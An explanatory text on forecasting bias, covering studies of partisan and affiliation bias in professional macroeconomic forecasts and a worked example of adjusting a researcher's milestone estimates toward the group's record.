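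Even a well-measured bias can depend on the subject and the circumstances. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert found that Republican economists predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones when a Republican was president. The bias appeared only in growth forecasts, and not, for example, in those of inflation or unemployment. Lakdawala says the study was possible because the Wall Street Journal publishes forecasters' names, which let the researchers identify the politics of 122 of them. Bias can also depend on a forecaster's employer. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2007) found evidence for the link between publicity and extreme forecasts that Laster and colleagues reported.

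A funder can instead start with the group's record and adjust part of the way towards the individual's. Suppose the group's milestones typically take 1.5 times as long as forecast, and one researcher's have typically taken three times as long. If the standard deviation of lasting differences between researchers is half that of the variation among one person's milestones, both on a log scale, the funder would multiply that researcher's estimates by about 1.9 after two milestones and about 2.5 after ten. An estimate of 8 years would become about 15 or 20 years, respectively.
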